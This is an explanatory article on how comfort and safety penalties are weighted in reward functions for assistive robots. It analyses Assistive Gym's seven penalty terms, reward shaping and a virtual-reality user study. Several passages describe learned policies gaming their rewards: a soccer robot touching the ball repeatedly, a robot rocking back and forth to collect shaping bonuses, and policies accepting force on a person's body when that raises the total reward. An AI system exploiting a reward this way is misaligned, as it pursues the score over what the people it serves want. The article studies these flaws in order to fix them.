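# Weighted penalties for human comfort and safety in robot reward functions

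## How comfort and safety costs enter a robot's reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores what is happening at each time step, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to make the total score as large as it can. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk and handle objects. Researchers have also used it, mostly in simulation, to train robot arms to feed, bathe and dress people who need help.

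If a robot is rewarded only for getting food into a person's mouth, its reward doesn't depend on how gently it does so. Designers therefore subtract from the reward when the robot presses hard, moves fast, spills something or comes too close to someone. Each subtraction is called a *penalty term* and is multiplied by a *weight*, which sets how much it counts.

Designers need these penalty terms because no sensor measures comfort. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives passenger discomfort as an example of something a designer usually cannot measure directly and must replace with measurable stand-ins. Robots also cannot learn what hurts by trial and error on people. In *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), each simulated care robot practised for 50,000 runs of 20 simulated seconds, or about 278 hours of continuous handling, much of it clumsy.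 Nobody could ask a patient to sit through that, so the robots practised on a simulated body. Because a simulated body cannot report discomfort, the designer has to infer it from quantities available in the simulator, such as force and speed.

### Steps, runs and totals

The robot acts in short time steps, ten per second in Assistive Gym. At each step it receives some information about the *state* of the world, such as the angles of its own joints, the force on its hand, and the position of the person's head. It then takes an *action*, for instance a small change in each joint angle. The world moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number.

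The learned rule that leads from what the robot senses to what it does next is its *policy*. One complete run from start to finish is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, add up the rewards along a trajectory to get its total:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which can depend on the current state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state. A run that passes through $T$ states has $T-1$ rewards, one for each move from a state to the next. Training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward. A robot can therefore learn to accept a penalty from any penalty term in exchange for a larger reward later.

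Most training algorithms also *discount* rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later harms weigh less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a spill ten seconds from now counts for only 37% as much as a spill now. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and leave it out when they work out which behaviour a reward function favours. The worked example below also leaves it out.

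### The weighted sum and the choices inside it

With penalty terms included, the reward at step $t$ has this general form:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - \sum_i w_i\, c_i(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $r^{\text{task}}_t$ is the *task reward*, which measures progress on the job, each $c_i$ is a cost such as contact force, and each $w_i$ is its weight. Published versions differ in small ways. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from video, splits the task reward into several separately weighted terms. In mjlab's *Rewards*, a manual page for a robot-training library, the user adds every term and gives the unwanted ones a negative weight, which is equivalent. Erickson and colleagues gather their penalty terms into a *preference reward*, which represents how a person wants the task done, and combine it with the task reward.

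To use the formula, a designer has to make several decisions, starting with what to measure. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a set of simulated training tasks, lists high contact force and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) among its common penalties. If the designer leaves a quantity out, the reward function doesn't account for it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not penalized for a rough ride, which may well learn to accelerate and brake hard. Counting the same harm twice is also a problem. Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, for example, would penalize a car twice for a dented bumper.

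*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from the Isaac Lab library, contains ready-made examples of all the common shapes a cost can take. The table applies these shapes to a force $F$ on a person's skin, in newtons (N), with an illustrative threshold of 10 N. One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.

| Shape of the cost | Formula | 5 N | 12 N | 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $F$ | 5 | 12 | 20 |
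| Squared | $F^2$ | 25 | 144 | 400 |
| Zero below a threshold | $\max(0, F - 10)$ | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Event | 1 if $F > 10$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the linear penalty, one step at 20 N is penalized as much as four steps at 5 N. Under the squared penalty, it is penalized four times as much, so the robot does better to spread its force over more steps and avoid peaks. A threshold leaves light contact unpenalized, which suits tasks like washing an arm, where the robot has to touch the person. The event penalty is the same at 12 N and 20 N, so once the robot exceeds the limit, that term doesn't discourage it from pressing harder. The simulated humanoid in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has a penalty of this type, with a weight of 10 for every joint outside its allowed range, no matter how far outside.

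Weights in a reward function can't be compared directly when their terms use different units. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains simulated walking robots, uses 23 reward terms with weights from 0.0001 to 40. The weight is 40 for overshooting the joint limits and only 0.0004 for joint torque (turning force), but torques are large numbers and are squared, while an overshoot in radians is a small number. Taking the published weights at face value and assuming that all joints behave alike, a torque of 50 newton-metres gives a penalty of $0.0004 \times 50^2 = 1$, and an overshoot of 0.025 radians, about one and a half degrees, gives a penalty of $40 \times 0.025 = 1$.

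Decision analysts often rescale each quantity so that the worst available outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight should then grow with the gap between worst and best. If the only options are 3 N and 4 N, force should hardly affect the choice, however much the person dislikes force in general. People are not good at allowing for this. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights people gave when they rated importance directly did not respond to the range at all. An engineer who gives force a large weight just because it "matters a lot" is making a very similar mistake.

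The length of a time step can also change the effect of a weight. With four times as many steps per second, the same two seconds of pressing incurs four times as many penalties. To prevent this, mjlab by default multiplies every term by the step length, so that a task has the same expected total at 50 steps per second as at 200. This works for penalties that build up over time, but badly for an event that lasts a single step. A spill with a weight of 10 would incur a penalty of 0.2 at 50 steps per second and 0.05 at 200.

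The designer also decides when each term applies. Assistive Gym has on/off switches for its seven penalty terms, and it treats force near the place that needs help differently from force elsewhere on the body. For example, a spoon has to touch the mouth but should not press on the cheek.

### One cup, two ways of carrying it

An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. A robot brings a cup to someone in a chair. Delivery adds 20 to the reward, each second subtracts 1, and each newton of peak force against the person's hand subtracts $w$. The fast run takes 4 seconds and pushes the cup into the hand with 12 N. The gentle run takes 10 seconds and presses with 3 N. The robot can also stay still until the run times out after 20 seconds, for a reward of −20.

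| Force weight $w$ | Fast run, $16 - 12w$ | Gentle run, $10 - 3w$ | No delivery | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | −20 | Fast |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | −20 | Gentle |
| 12 | −128 | −26 | −20 | No delivery |

Only one weight changes between the rows; the robot, the cup and the person stay the same. At a weight of 0.5 the robot shoves, at 1 it takes longer but doesn't shove, and at a very large weight it never brings the cup.

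The ratio of the force weight to the time weight is an *exchange rate* that sets how many seconds of delay the reward function treats as equal to one newton. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines the general idea as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. With $w = 0.5$, a newton is worth half a second. The gentle run takes 6 seconds longer and exerts 9 N less on the person, so it scores higher when a newton is worth more than two thirds of a second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least force designers to state these rates openly. Chances of harm also have exchange rates, and for cars they yield an *indifference point*, such as the crash rate at which driving scores no higher than staying parked.

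Only the ratios between these numbers affect which policy is best. Multiplying all three by 10, so that delivery earns 200, each second subtracts 10 and each newton subtracts 5, changes the totals in the first row to 100, 85 and −200 but leaves their order and the best policy the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, carry this fact over from utility theory, and Shi and Knox use it to reduce the search for $n$ weights to a search for their direction, which has only $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. A reader therefore can't interpret a published force weight of 0.01 without also knowing the size of the task reward.

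Adding a constant at each step can change which run scores highest when runs differ in length. Many reward functions give a robot a small reward for every step in which it has not fallen over or otherwise failed. Suppose the cup robot earned an extra 2 per second this way, with the force weight $w$ still at 0.5. The fast run would total 18, the gentle run 28.5 and doing nothing 20. The gentle run would now score highest, and doing nothing would score higher than the fast run.

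Scaling the whole reward also matters more in practice than in theory, because real training algorithms do not always find the best policy. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* divides its whole reward by 10 to keep training stable. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) multiplies the reward by 0.05 in its training rule because a small factor played a significant role in stability in simulation. These constants do not change the relative weights of the reward terms, but they can affect whether the robot learns anything.

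The cup example also shows why tuning a weight is awkward. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.6 changes nothing, but raising it further to 0.7 cuts the force by three quarters. A real robot has far more than two trajectories to choose from, so its behaviour will often shift more gradually. Even so, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) warns that doubling a weight need not double the intended effect. It also criticises this guesswork for leaving engineers to settle trade-offs that the people affected should decide. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), however, found that a fairly wide range of weights worked for simulated human arms trained on pointing and tracking tasks. The main danger was an effort penalty so heavy that the arm failed at the task, much like the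 cup robot in the last row.

When a reward function is a weighted sum, enough task reward can always outweigh the penalty for using more force, as long as the penalty's weight is finite. A designer who wants to prevent this trade-off needs a *hard limit*, a bound on force that the robot must not cross whatever it would gain.

### Costs people care about and bonuses that help training

Reward functions also contain terms meant to help the robot learn rather than to represent what people want. A robot rewarded only for delivering a cup may take a very long time to deliver one by accident, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called *reward shaping*. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soccer-playing robot with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying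 to win. Similarly, a robot that gets a bonus for every step that brings the cup closer to its destination could move back and forth, collecting the bonus each time it moves forward.

Ng and colleagues found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and pays the robot the change in score,

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state after $s$. Let the score be minus the distance to the person in metres, and ignore discounting. Moving the cup from 2 metres to 1.5 earns 0.5, and moving it back loses 0.5, so rocking earns nothing. Every run that starts 2 metres away and ends at the person's hand collects exactly 2 in bonuses, whatever happens in between. The fast and gentle runs both gain 2 and the gap between them stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy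 come out on top, unless the designer knows more about the task. The guarantee is easy to lose. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how one later method for converting arbitrary bonuses into this safe form turned out to be able to change the best policy after all.

Unlike a shaping bonus, a penalty for force on a person's hand should depend on how the cup travelled, because it is meant to change which run scores highest. If a perfect training algorithm needed no hints, the designer could delete the shaping bonus and lose nothing, but without the force penalty the robot would go back to shoving.

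It can be unclear whether a penalty measures a real outcome or only a hint of one. A penalty on the speed of the robot's *end effector*, the hand or tool at the end of its arm, may be there because people dislike fast movement near their faces, or because slow hands usually press less. In the second case, a quick, soft movement loses reward needlessly. The difference matters because, as Knox and colleagues explain, trading one real outcome against another at the right weights improves the overall result, but trading a real outcome for more of a hint can make the result worse while the total reward goes up. The formula alone does not show which case applies, or even whether the penalty has anything to do with people. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), for example, uses penalties on torque, speed and jitter for a bicycle robot that balances and jumps with nobody on it.

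## Assistive Gym: seven penalties with one set of weights

When Erickson and colleagues released Assistive Gym as free software in 2019, they included one set of comfort weights for all of its tasks. Other researchers have since reused these weights.

The simulator covers six kinds of everyday help. A robot scratches an itch on a person's right arm, washes that arm with a cloth, tips a cup of water to the mouth, brings food on a spoon, pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm, or lifts an arm that hangs off the bed and lays it beside the torso. Small spheres represent the food and water. The two-armed PR2 and Baxter and the one-armed Jaco and Sawyer, all commercial robots, can each attempt every task. The simulated person is a man or woman of median build with 40 movable joints, and the simulator randomly adds a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion.

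Assistive Gym also protects the simulated person in two ways besides the penalties. Erickson and colleagues capped the strength of the robots' motors to make the robots less likely to learn to push hard. They also used a neural network, trained on recordings of human movement, to check whether a real arm could reach each pose. If it couldn't, the simulator returns the arm to its position one step earlier. This keeps the arm from bending too far, but no penalty covers holding a joint at its limit, so a robot that pushes an arm as far as it will go loses reward only for the force it uses.

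### The seven costs and their switches

The preference reward, which the simulator adds to the task reward at each step, is

$$r_H(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\,\omega_i\,C_i(s),$$

where $C_i$ is one of seven costs, $\omega_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha_i$ is a switch that is 1 if the cost applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't. The last column of the table is not from the paper. It divides 1 by each weight to show how much of a cost, in a single step, takes one point off the reward. It assumes that speeds are in metres per second and forces in newtons.

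| Cost | What it measures | Weight | Amount that costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_v$ | Speed of the left end effector plus speed of the right | 0.25 | 4 m/s in total |
| $C_f$ | Force away from the place that needs help | 0.01 | 100 N |
| $C_{hf}$ | Force above 10 N near that place | 0.05 | 20 N |
| $C_{fd}$ | Food or water spilled on the person | 1 | 1 unit |
| $C_{fdv}$ | Speed of food or water entering the mouth | 1 | 1 m/s |
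| $C_d$ | Force of clothing on the body | 0.01 | 100 N |
| $C_p$ | High pressure from large tools | 0.01 | 100 units |

Pressure has its own term because some tasks need a lot of force. Lifting a person's arm, for example, is safe enough if a broad tool spreads the arm's weight, so Erickson and colleagues wanted to penalize concentrated force in particular.

*DynaMITE-RL* (2024), which trains a robot to scratch an itch that moves along the arm, uses only the first three penalties. *PrefCLM* (2024) uses the first five for a feeding robot. The penalties they share have the same weights, so each newton of force on the wrong part of the body carries a penalty of 0.01 whether the robot is feeding or scratching.

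Erickson and colleagues print an equation for the speed penalty only and refer readers to the source code for the others. Two later descriptions of the software fill in some of the missing detail but differ from the paper in places. One is *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Assisted Tasks*, Civit Bertran's 2020 master's thesis, which covers training a Sawyer robot to wash an arm. For a one-armed robot, the paper sets the left and right speeds equal, so the same hand counts twice. The thesis counts it once, which would halve the speed penalty. The paper also defines the off-target penalty by where the force lands, whereas the thesis counts force from any part of the robot other than the tool.

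The thesis also clarifies that once the force passes 10 N, the penalty applies to the whole force, not just the excess. Near the target, the penalty therefore jumps from zero at 9.9 N to 0.05 × 10.1, or about 0.5, at 10.1 N. This gives the robot a strong reason to stay just under the threshold, but no reason to press with 3 N if 9 N also works.

Both later descriptions include a penalty on the size of the robot's joint movements, which the Assistive Gym paper doesn't mention. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which Erickson co-authored, lists this penalty in the task rewards for feeding and scratching. It also shows that spilled food spheres affect the task reward when they land on the floor and the preference reward when they hit the person.

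The paper gives no weights for the task reward, so readers can compare the seven penalties with one another but can't work out how much discomfort the robot will cause to finish the task.

### What the weights treat as equal

The comparisons in this part follow from the published weights, but Erickson and colleagues do not make them. If one unit of spilled food means one sphere landing on the person, it carries the same penalty as 100 N of off-target force for one step. That is roughly the weight of 10 kilograms pressing on a cheek or shoulder for a tenth of a second. A force of 10 N lasting a full second would carry the same penalty. Most people would surely prefer a crumb on their shirt to 100 N of force on their face, even for a tenth of a second.

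The two force weights are also odd when compared. A steady 20 N near the mouth incurs a penalty of 1 point per step, but 20 N on the cheek incurs only 0.2. Below 10 N the order is reversed, because only force away from the target is penalized. The weights therefore favor the right place for gentle contact but penalize hard contact there five times as much as in the wrong place. This result doesn't depend much on how the software handles the threshold. Even if only the excess over 10 N counted, the penalty would be lower in the wrong place for any force above 12.5 N.

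Using one set of weights for every task gives comfort more importance in some tasks than in others. With a person who keeps still, the best robot averaged a total reward of 108.5 in feeding and 436.0 in drinking. One spilled unit therefore lowers the total by about 0.9% in feeding and 0.2% in drinking. This comparison is rough, because the penalty's effect on the robot's behavior depends on how much extra task reward the robot can get by risking a spill.

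Erickson and colleagues report no survey, experiment or clinical measurement to support any of the seven weights. They cite earlier research to show that preferences matter in how robots move around humans, but they call their own set of weights a baseline, and the round values look hand-picked. For the 10 N threshold, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) cite one of their own earlier papers on robot dressing. The citation appears in *Assistive VR Gym*, which let people test the trained robots in virtual reality.

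Hand-picked weights are reasonable in a first version of a simulator, and anyone can change them. But later work has tended to treat them as the correct answer that an algorithm should recover. *PrefCLM* uses the default weights and calls the simulator's rewards "ground-truth". Tien and colleagues, who fit rewards to simulated comparisons, use them as the true reward that decides which of two runs is better. An algorithm that recovers these weights perfectly has reproduced the simulator designers' guess about comfort. This is fine for comparing algorithms, but it isn't evidence that a patient would like the result.

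Some later projects allow for differences between people. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) assumes the robot doesn't know the person's preference reward at the start, and *Assistax* (2025) replaces the blanket penalties on force and speed with preferred ranges.

### The speed penalty depends on distance

The first cost is supposed to discourage fast movement near the person, but the calculation below, which is not in the paper, shows that it has a different effect.

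Take a one-armed robot and let $v_t$ be the speed of its hand at step $t$. By the paper's equation the penalty at that step is $0.25(v_t + v_t) = 0.5v_t$. Each step lasts $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, so the hand moves $v_t\,\Delta t$ metres in it. Without discounting, the penalty over a whole run is

$$\sum_t 0.5\,v_t = \frac{0.5}{0.1}\sum_t v_t\,\Delta t = 5L,$$

where $L$ is the length of the hand's path in metres. Speed has dropped out. Going twice as fast doubles the penalty per step and halves the number of steps, so moving one metre costs 5 points at any speed. (If the hand counts only once, as in Civit Bertran's description, it costs 2.5.)

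If the penalty were squared instead, at $0.5v_t^2$ per step, moving a metre at constant speed $v$ would incur a total penalty of $5v$, and moving half as fast would halve it. For a given distance and time, steady movement would also incur the smallest penalty. The published penalty is the same for a hand that lunges, stops and lunges again as for one that moves smoothly along the same path.

The table compares the two for a hand that moves one metre in a straight line to the target. The last column shows one part of the task reward, a penalty at every step proportional to the robot's remaining distance from the target. This penalty appears in the feeding and scratching rewards that Tien and colleagues list, and the column assumes it has a weight of 1.

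| Speed | Time | Published speed cost | Squared speed cost | Cost of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 10 s | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The slow approach loses 45 more points than the fast one for being far from the target, and the speed penalty doesn't offset any of that loss, so together the two terms favor hurrying. A squared speed penalty would penalize the fast approach more than the slow one, but with the same weight the best speed in this example would still be 1 m/s, which is very fast for a spoon heading towards a face. Lowering the best speed to 0.25 m/s would take a weight 16 times as large.

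The penalty on joint movements in Tien and colleagues' version doesn't help either, because it is about the same for fast and slow versions of one movement. It is the length of the vector of joint changes, without a square, so it adds up to the length of the path that the joints travel.

Discounting changes the result a little. *DynaMITE-RL* trained its scratching robot with a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, the one-metre movement loses 3.2 points at 0.1 m/s and 4.8 at 1 m/s, because the slow movement lasts longer and its later penalties are discounted more. But the slow run still loses about 37 points for its distance from the target, compared with 5 for the fast one. Other terms can slow the robot indirectly, since a fast spoon is more likely to spill and a fast hand hits harder. The weak motors also limit its speed.

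The term discourages detours and pointless waving, which people may well dislike. However, its penalty on movement is strange next to the other weights. For a one-armed robot, 20 centimetres of extra hand movement is penalized as much as one sphere of food on the person, and a metre as much as pressing on the wrong part of the body with 50 N for a full second. The robot would therefore gain reward by pressing that hard on someone's shoulder for less than a second if doing so saved a metre of travel.

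These amounts are large enough to matter in practice. Civit Bertran's trained Sawyer washed a straight arm at an average hand speed of 19.5 cm/s. At that speed the hand travels 3.9 metres in a 20-second run, which gives a speed penalty of about 19 points by the paper's equation, and the run scored 126. The force on the arm averaged 2.3 N and peaked at 4.1 N, well below the threshold for a penalty. With the arm bent, the force peaked at 16.3 N and the run scored 87. By the thesis's description of the threshold, one step at that peak force incurs a penalty of 0.8 points, as much as moving the hand 16 centimetres. Civit Bertran suggested more training to fix this. That might work, but removing such a peak would raise the total reward by less than 1%.

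### Training and results

Erickson and colleagues trained the robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy changes in one update. The policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

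For each pairing of a robot and a task, 36 copies of the simulation ran in parallel until they had completed the 50,000 runs. This took 2 hours for scratching, 19 hours for drinking and about six days for dressing, which also required simulating cloth. The team repeated each training three times from different random starting points and kept the policy with the highest average reward over its last 360 runs. They then tested it on 100 new runs.

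In the first experiment, the person tried to hold still. In the second, the person had just enough strength to lift the arm and head against gravity, and a second policy controlled those movements. The paper gives a success rate only for whichever robot earned the highest reward.

| Task | Still person | Moving person | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 88% (Baxter) | 99% (PR2) | 11 |
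| Drinking | 72% (Sawyer) | 79% (PR2) | 7 |
| Scratching | 54% (Jaco) | 68% (Jaco) | 14 |
| Dressing | 26% (PR2) | 89% (Sawyer) | 63 |
| Bathing | 24% (Sawyer) | 81% (Jaco) | 57 |
| Arm lifting | 8% (PR2) | not tested | n/a |

Erickson and colleagues report an average improvement of 30.4%, which is the mean of the last column and so a gain in percentage points. Dressing and bathing account for most of it. A person who can push an arm into a sleeve, or turn it over to be washed, does a large part of the job. The team left out arm lifting because the robot often doesn't need to lift the arm of a person who can move.

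These figures are favourable because each is the best of twelve results, from four robots trained three times each. The best robot also differs in four of the five comparisons. For each robot taken separately, a moving person raised the average reward in 16 of 20 cases and lowered it in the other four, including a drop from 225 to 83 for Baxter's scratching task.

None of the success rates measures comfort. According to *Assistive VR Gym*, a robot succeeds at feeding or drinking if 75% of the food or water reaches the mouth, at scratching if it makes 25 scratching motions near the itch, and at bathing if it wipes off 30% of the markers on the arm. A robot could meet any of these standards while pressing hard on the person. The average rewards include the comfort penalties, but Erickson and colleagues don't report each term separately, so a reward of 108 in feeding could come from a gentle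 robot that drops some food or a rough one that drops none.

### Lifting an arm with the wrong side of the tool

Arm lifting had the worst results. All four robots finished with negative average rewards, from −162 for the PR2 to −228 for Baxter. The trained policies often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the scooping tool, even though its broad surface could have carried the arm. This put high pressure on the arm and greatly reduced the reward.

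Suppose the tool presses with 30 N. Over a broad surface of 60 cm², the pressure is 0.5 N/cm². Over an edge of 3 cm², it is 10 N/cm², twenty times as much. (These areas are invented for illustration.) The pressure term measures the right thing here, since a narrow edge digging into an arm hurts more than a broad one. The effect of the 0.01 weight is less clear because the paper gives no unit for pressure. In N/cm², the penalty for the edge would be 0.1 points per step. In pascals, the standard unit, it would be 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with average totals of around −200 for a whole run.

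The most likely explanation for this behaviour is that training got stuck on a poor policy. A badly chosen weight on the pressure penalty would not explain it alone. If the penalty were too light, a well-trained robot would use the edge, accept the penalty and usually succeed in collecting the reward for lifting the arm, but the best robot succeeded in only 8% of runs. If the penalty were too heavy, a well-trained robot would keep away from the arm, like the cup robot that never delivers, but these robots touched the arm and pressed on it.

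Nobody has reported what a motionless robot would score, which weakens this argument. Suppose the tool starts half a metre from the arm, the arm lies 40 centimetres from where it should be, and the robot loses reward for both distances at every step with a weight of 1. A robot that did nothing for 200 steps would then score −180. The trained robots scored about the same, so lifting the arm partway on the thin edge might have scored no worse than leaving it alone. In that case the weights would be part of the problem.

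A small replication gives some support to the idea that training got stuck. For *A Study of Assistive Robotics in Simulation Environment*, a high-school research project, Ava Shi trained six robots on the same task for a tenth as many steps as Erickson's team. The robots succeeded in 0 to 2% of runs, with average rewards between −170 and −201. The setups differed, so the comparison is loose, but the additional training seems to have improved the Erickson team's results very little.

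The task is also hard because the robot must use weakened motors to get the tool under a hanging arm, turn the tool flat and raise it without letting the arm slide off. While the robot is still clumsy, it is penalized for pressure well before it earns any reward for lifting. A penalty weight that would be harmless for a perfect learner can therefore discourage a real one from making the attempts it needs to learn. Erickson and colleagues describe the difficulty as learning to lift the arm while respecting the person's preferences. When discussing the motor limits, they suggest that curriculum learning, which starts with easier versions of a problem, could help balance success against preferences.

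A fairly simple way to find the cause would be to steer the robot by hand through a good lift on the flat of the tool and score that run with the same reward function. If it scored higher than the trained policies, the fault would lie with training. A lower score would suggest that the weights were at fault, and if nobody could manage the lift at all, the tool or the motors would need changing. The paper includes no such run and no results with other pressure weights.

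### A person who shares the robot's reward

In the experiments with a moving person, Erickson and colleagues trained the person's policy alongside the robot's and gave both the same reward function, reasoning that people usually cooperate with someone who is helping them. Some of the resulting behaviour looks natural. In the scratching task with the Jaco, for example, the simulated person learned to turn an arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath.

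But this person's policy is trained only to maximize the robot's reward. If the weights penalize hard presses too lightly, the policy learns to tolerate them, rather than pull away from pain, whenever that raises the total reward. None of the seven penalties covers the person's own effort either, although the people who need such a robot may tire quickly or find it painful to move.

In the bathing task, for example, the Sawyer's average reward rose from 109 to 166 when the person could move. Civit Bertran recorded peak forces of about 20 N in this version, compared with 4.1 N for the robot that washed a still, straight arm. At 20 N the penalty is 1 point per step, so a few such peaks subtract little from the 57-point gain. A real patient might have told the robot to stop, but the simulated one was trained to maximise the same total reward as the robot.

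## Assistive Gym's trained robots tested by people in virtual reality

In 2020 Erickson and colleagues had real people take the simulated patient's place. Eight able-bodied participants, four women and four men aged 19 to 24, put on a virtual-reality headset and received help from two of Assistive Gym's robots, the PR2 and the Jaco. The robots that had done moderately well with simulated people often failed with real ones, and the researchers addressed this without changing the reward function.

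### How the experiment worked

Participants sat in a wheelchair for feeding, drinking and scratching, and lay on a hospital bed for bathing, with a matching wheelchair and bed in the simulation. The software scaled a simulated body to each participant's height and used the headset's position to move its head and bend its waist. Participants moved its arms with two handheld controllers. These gave only the position and angle of the hands, so the software estimated a plausible pose for the rest of each arm. Participants saw the scene through the simulated person's eyes.

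Each participant completed 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for every combination of four tasks, two robots and two policies. The *original policies* were slightly modified versions of the ones released with Assistive Gym. The *revised policies* came from a second round of training, after lab members had tried the originals in the headset and found them poor. The trials ran in random order. Participants knew the goal of each task and could move their head, arms and upper body to help the robot, but nobody told them how.

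Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot had succeeded, that they felt comfortable with how it assisted them, that they would be safe if it were real, and that it moved at an appropriate speed. The software also calculated Assistive Gym's usual rewards and success rates.

### Success rates and ratings

| Task and robot | Original, simulated people | Original, real people | Revised, real people |
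|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average, PR2** | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| **Average, Jaco** | 46% | 16% | 37% |

In simulation, both robots succeeded 46% of the time. With people in virtual reality, the PR2 did about as well as before, but the Jaco's success rate fell to 16%, and all of its successes were in feeding. In some failures, the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash, and the Jaco reached behind the wheelchair instead of scratching an arm. Erickson and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the robots to their positions, since the Jaco was fixed to the wheelchair while their software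 chose a good position for the PR2. The PR2 fed people more reliably than it fed the simulated person, perhaps because a real person can lean towards a spoon.

The revised policies helped the Jaco most, but it got worse at feeding. The PR2's gain of 5 percentage points over 32 trials amounts to fewer than two extra successes. Neither robot met the 30% standard for bathing in any trial with either policy, although the average bathing reward rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco.

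Three of the figures are also hard to explain. With eight participants and one trial each, a success rate has to be a multiple of 12.5%, so 45% and 42% are impossible. If the true values were the nearest possible ones above or below, the averages would be between 53% and 56% for the PR2 and between 34% and 41% for the Jaco, which would not change the overall result.

Participants noticed the failures, rating the original bathing policies an average of 1.2 out of 7 for success and the original scratching policies 3.3. Across all tasks, they rated the revised policies significantly higher for success, comfort and safety (p < 0.001 for each). Erickson and colleagues report no difference that significant for speed, which participants had already rated favourably with the original policies. The weakened motors may explain those favourable ratings, since Assistive Gym's speed penalty does little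 to slow a robot down.

The procedure may have favoured the revised policies, which got the better ratings. Before each task, participants had a practice trial, always with a revised policy, so they could learn how to move with that kind of robot. This practice can hardly explain a robot reaching behind the wheelchair, but it may have widened the gap in the ratings.

### Same reward, different bodies

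Erickson and colleagues trained both sets of policies with the same procedure and the same reward function, including its comfort penalties, and changed only the simulated people. In the original training, the simulated man and woman each had a fixed torso height and waist. A policy's input includes the position of the person's head or arm joints. If a real person is shorter or slouches, those positions can fall outside the range covered in training. The neural network's output can then be unpredictable, and the robot may move in the wrong direction.

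For the revised policies, the simulator picked a random torso height before every run, from 50 to 70 cm for men and from 44 to 64 cm for women, measured from the hipbone to the centre of the head. It also set each of the three waist joints to a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The participants' torsos measured 51 to 58 cm.

Erickson and colleagues then checked whether the new bodies resembled the participants. Torso heights in the original simulation differed significantly from the participants' (p < 0.001), but those in the revised simulation did not (p = 0.29). Head positions gave a similar result. This is weak evidence that the bodies match, because a test with so few people can easily miss a difference, and the simulated range is much wider than the real one. But a wide range is probably more useful for training than an exact match, since the training bodies need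 to include some like that of the person the robot assists.

Erickson and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the revised policies earned about the same rewards and succeeded about as often as the originals in simulation. But when real people supplied the movements, some of the revised policies scored differently from the originals on the same reward function. The Jaco's average drinking reward, for instance, was −92 with the original policy and 199 with the revised one.

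Running the original policies on simulated people of varied height and posture might have exposed the fault with less effort, before anyone put on a headset. Erickson and colleagues do not say whether they tried this.

### What the comfort ratings can check

The experiment tested the reward function, the simulated bodies, the training and the robot's position together. To test one weight, researchers would have to train two policies whose reward functions differed only in that weight and ask people to compare them. The researchers in this study didn't do that, so the better ratings don't show whether any of the seven weights was right.

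The headset also gave participants no sense of touch. The simulator calculated the force on the virtual arm and subtracted the penalty from the reward, but a participant would have felt no difference between 2 N and 40 N. Four of Assistive Gym's seven penalties concern force or pressure, so these comfort ratings cannot be used to check them. Participants could judge what they saw, such as a fast approach or spilled food.

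Even then, it is unclear what participants meant by comfort. A robot that backs away from the bed incurs no force penalty because it presses on nobody, yet participants' average comfort rating for the original policies was neutral or worse. The statement they rated was about comfort with "how the robot assisted me", which is hard to rate well when the robot gives no assistance. Some of the later rise in comfort may simply reflect the rise in success. This can't be checked against the rewards, because Erickson and colleagues again report only the totals.

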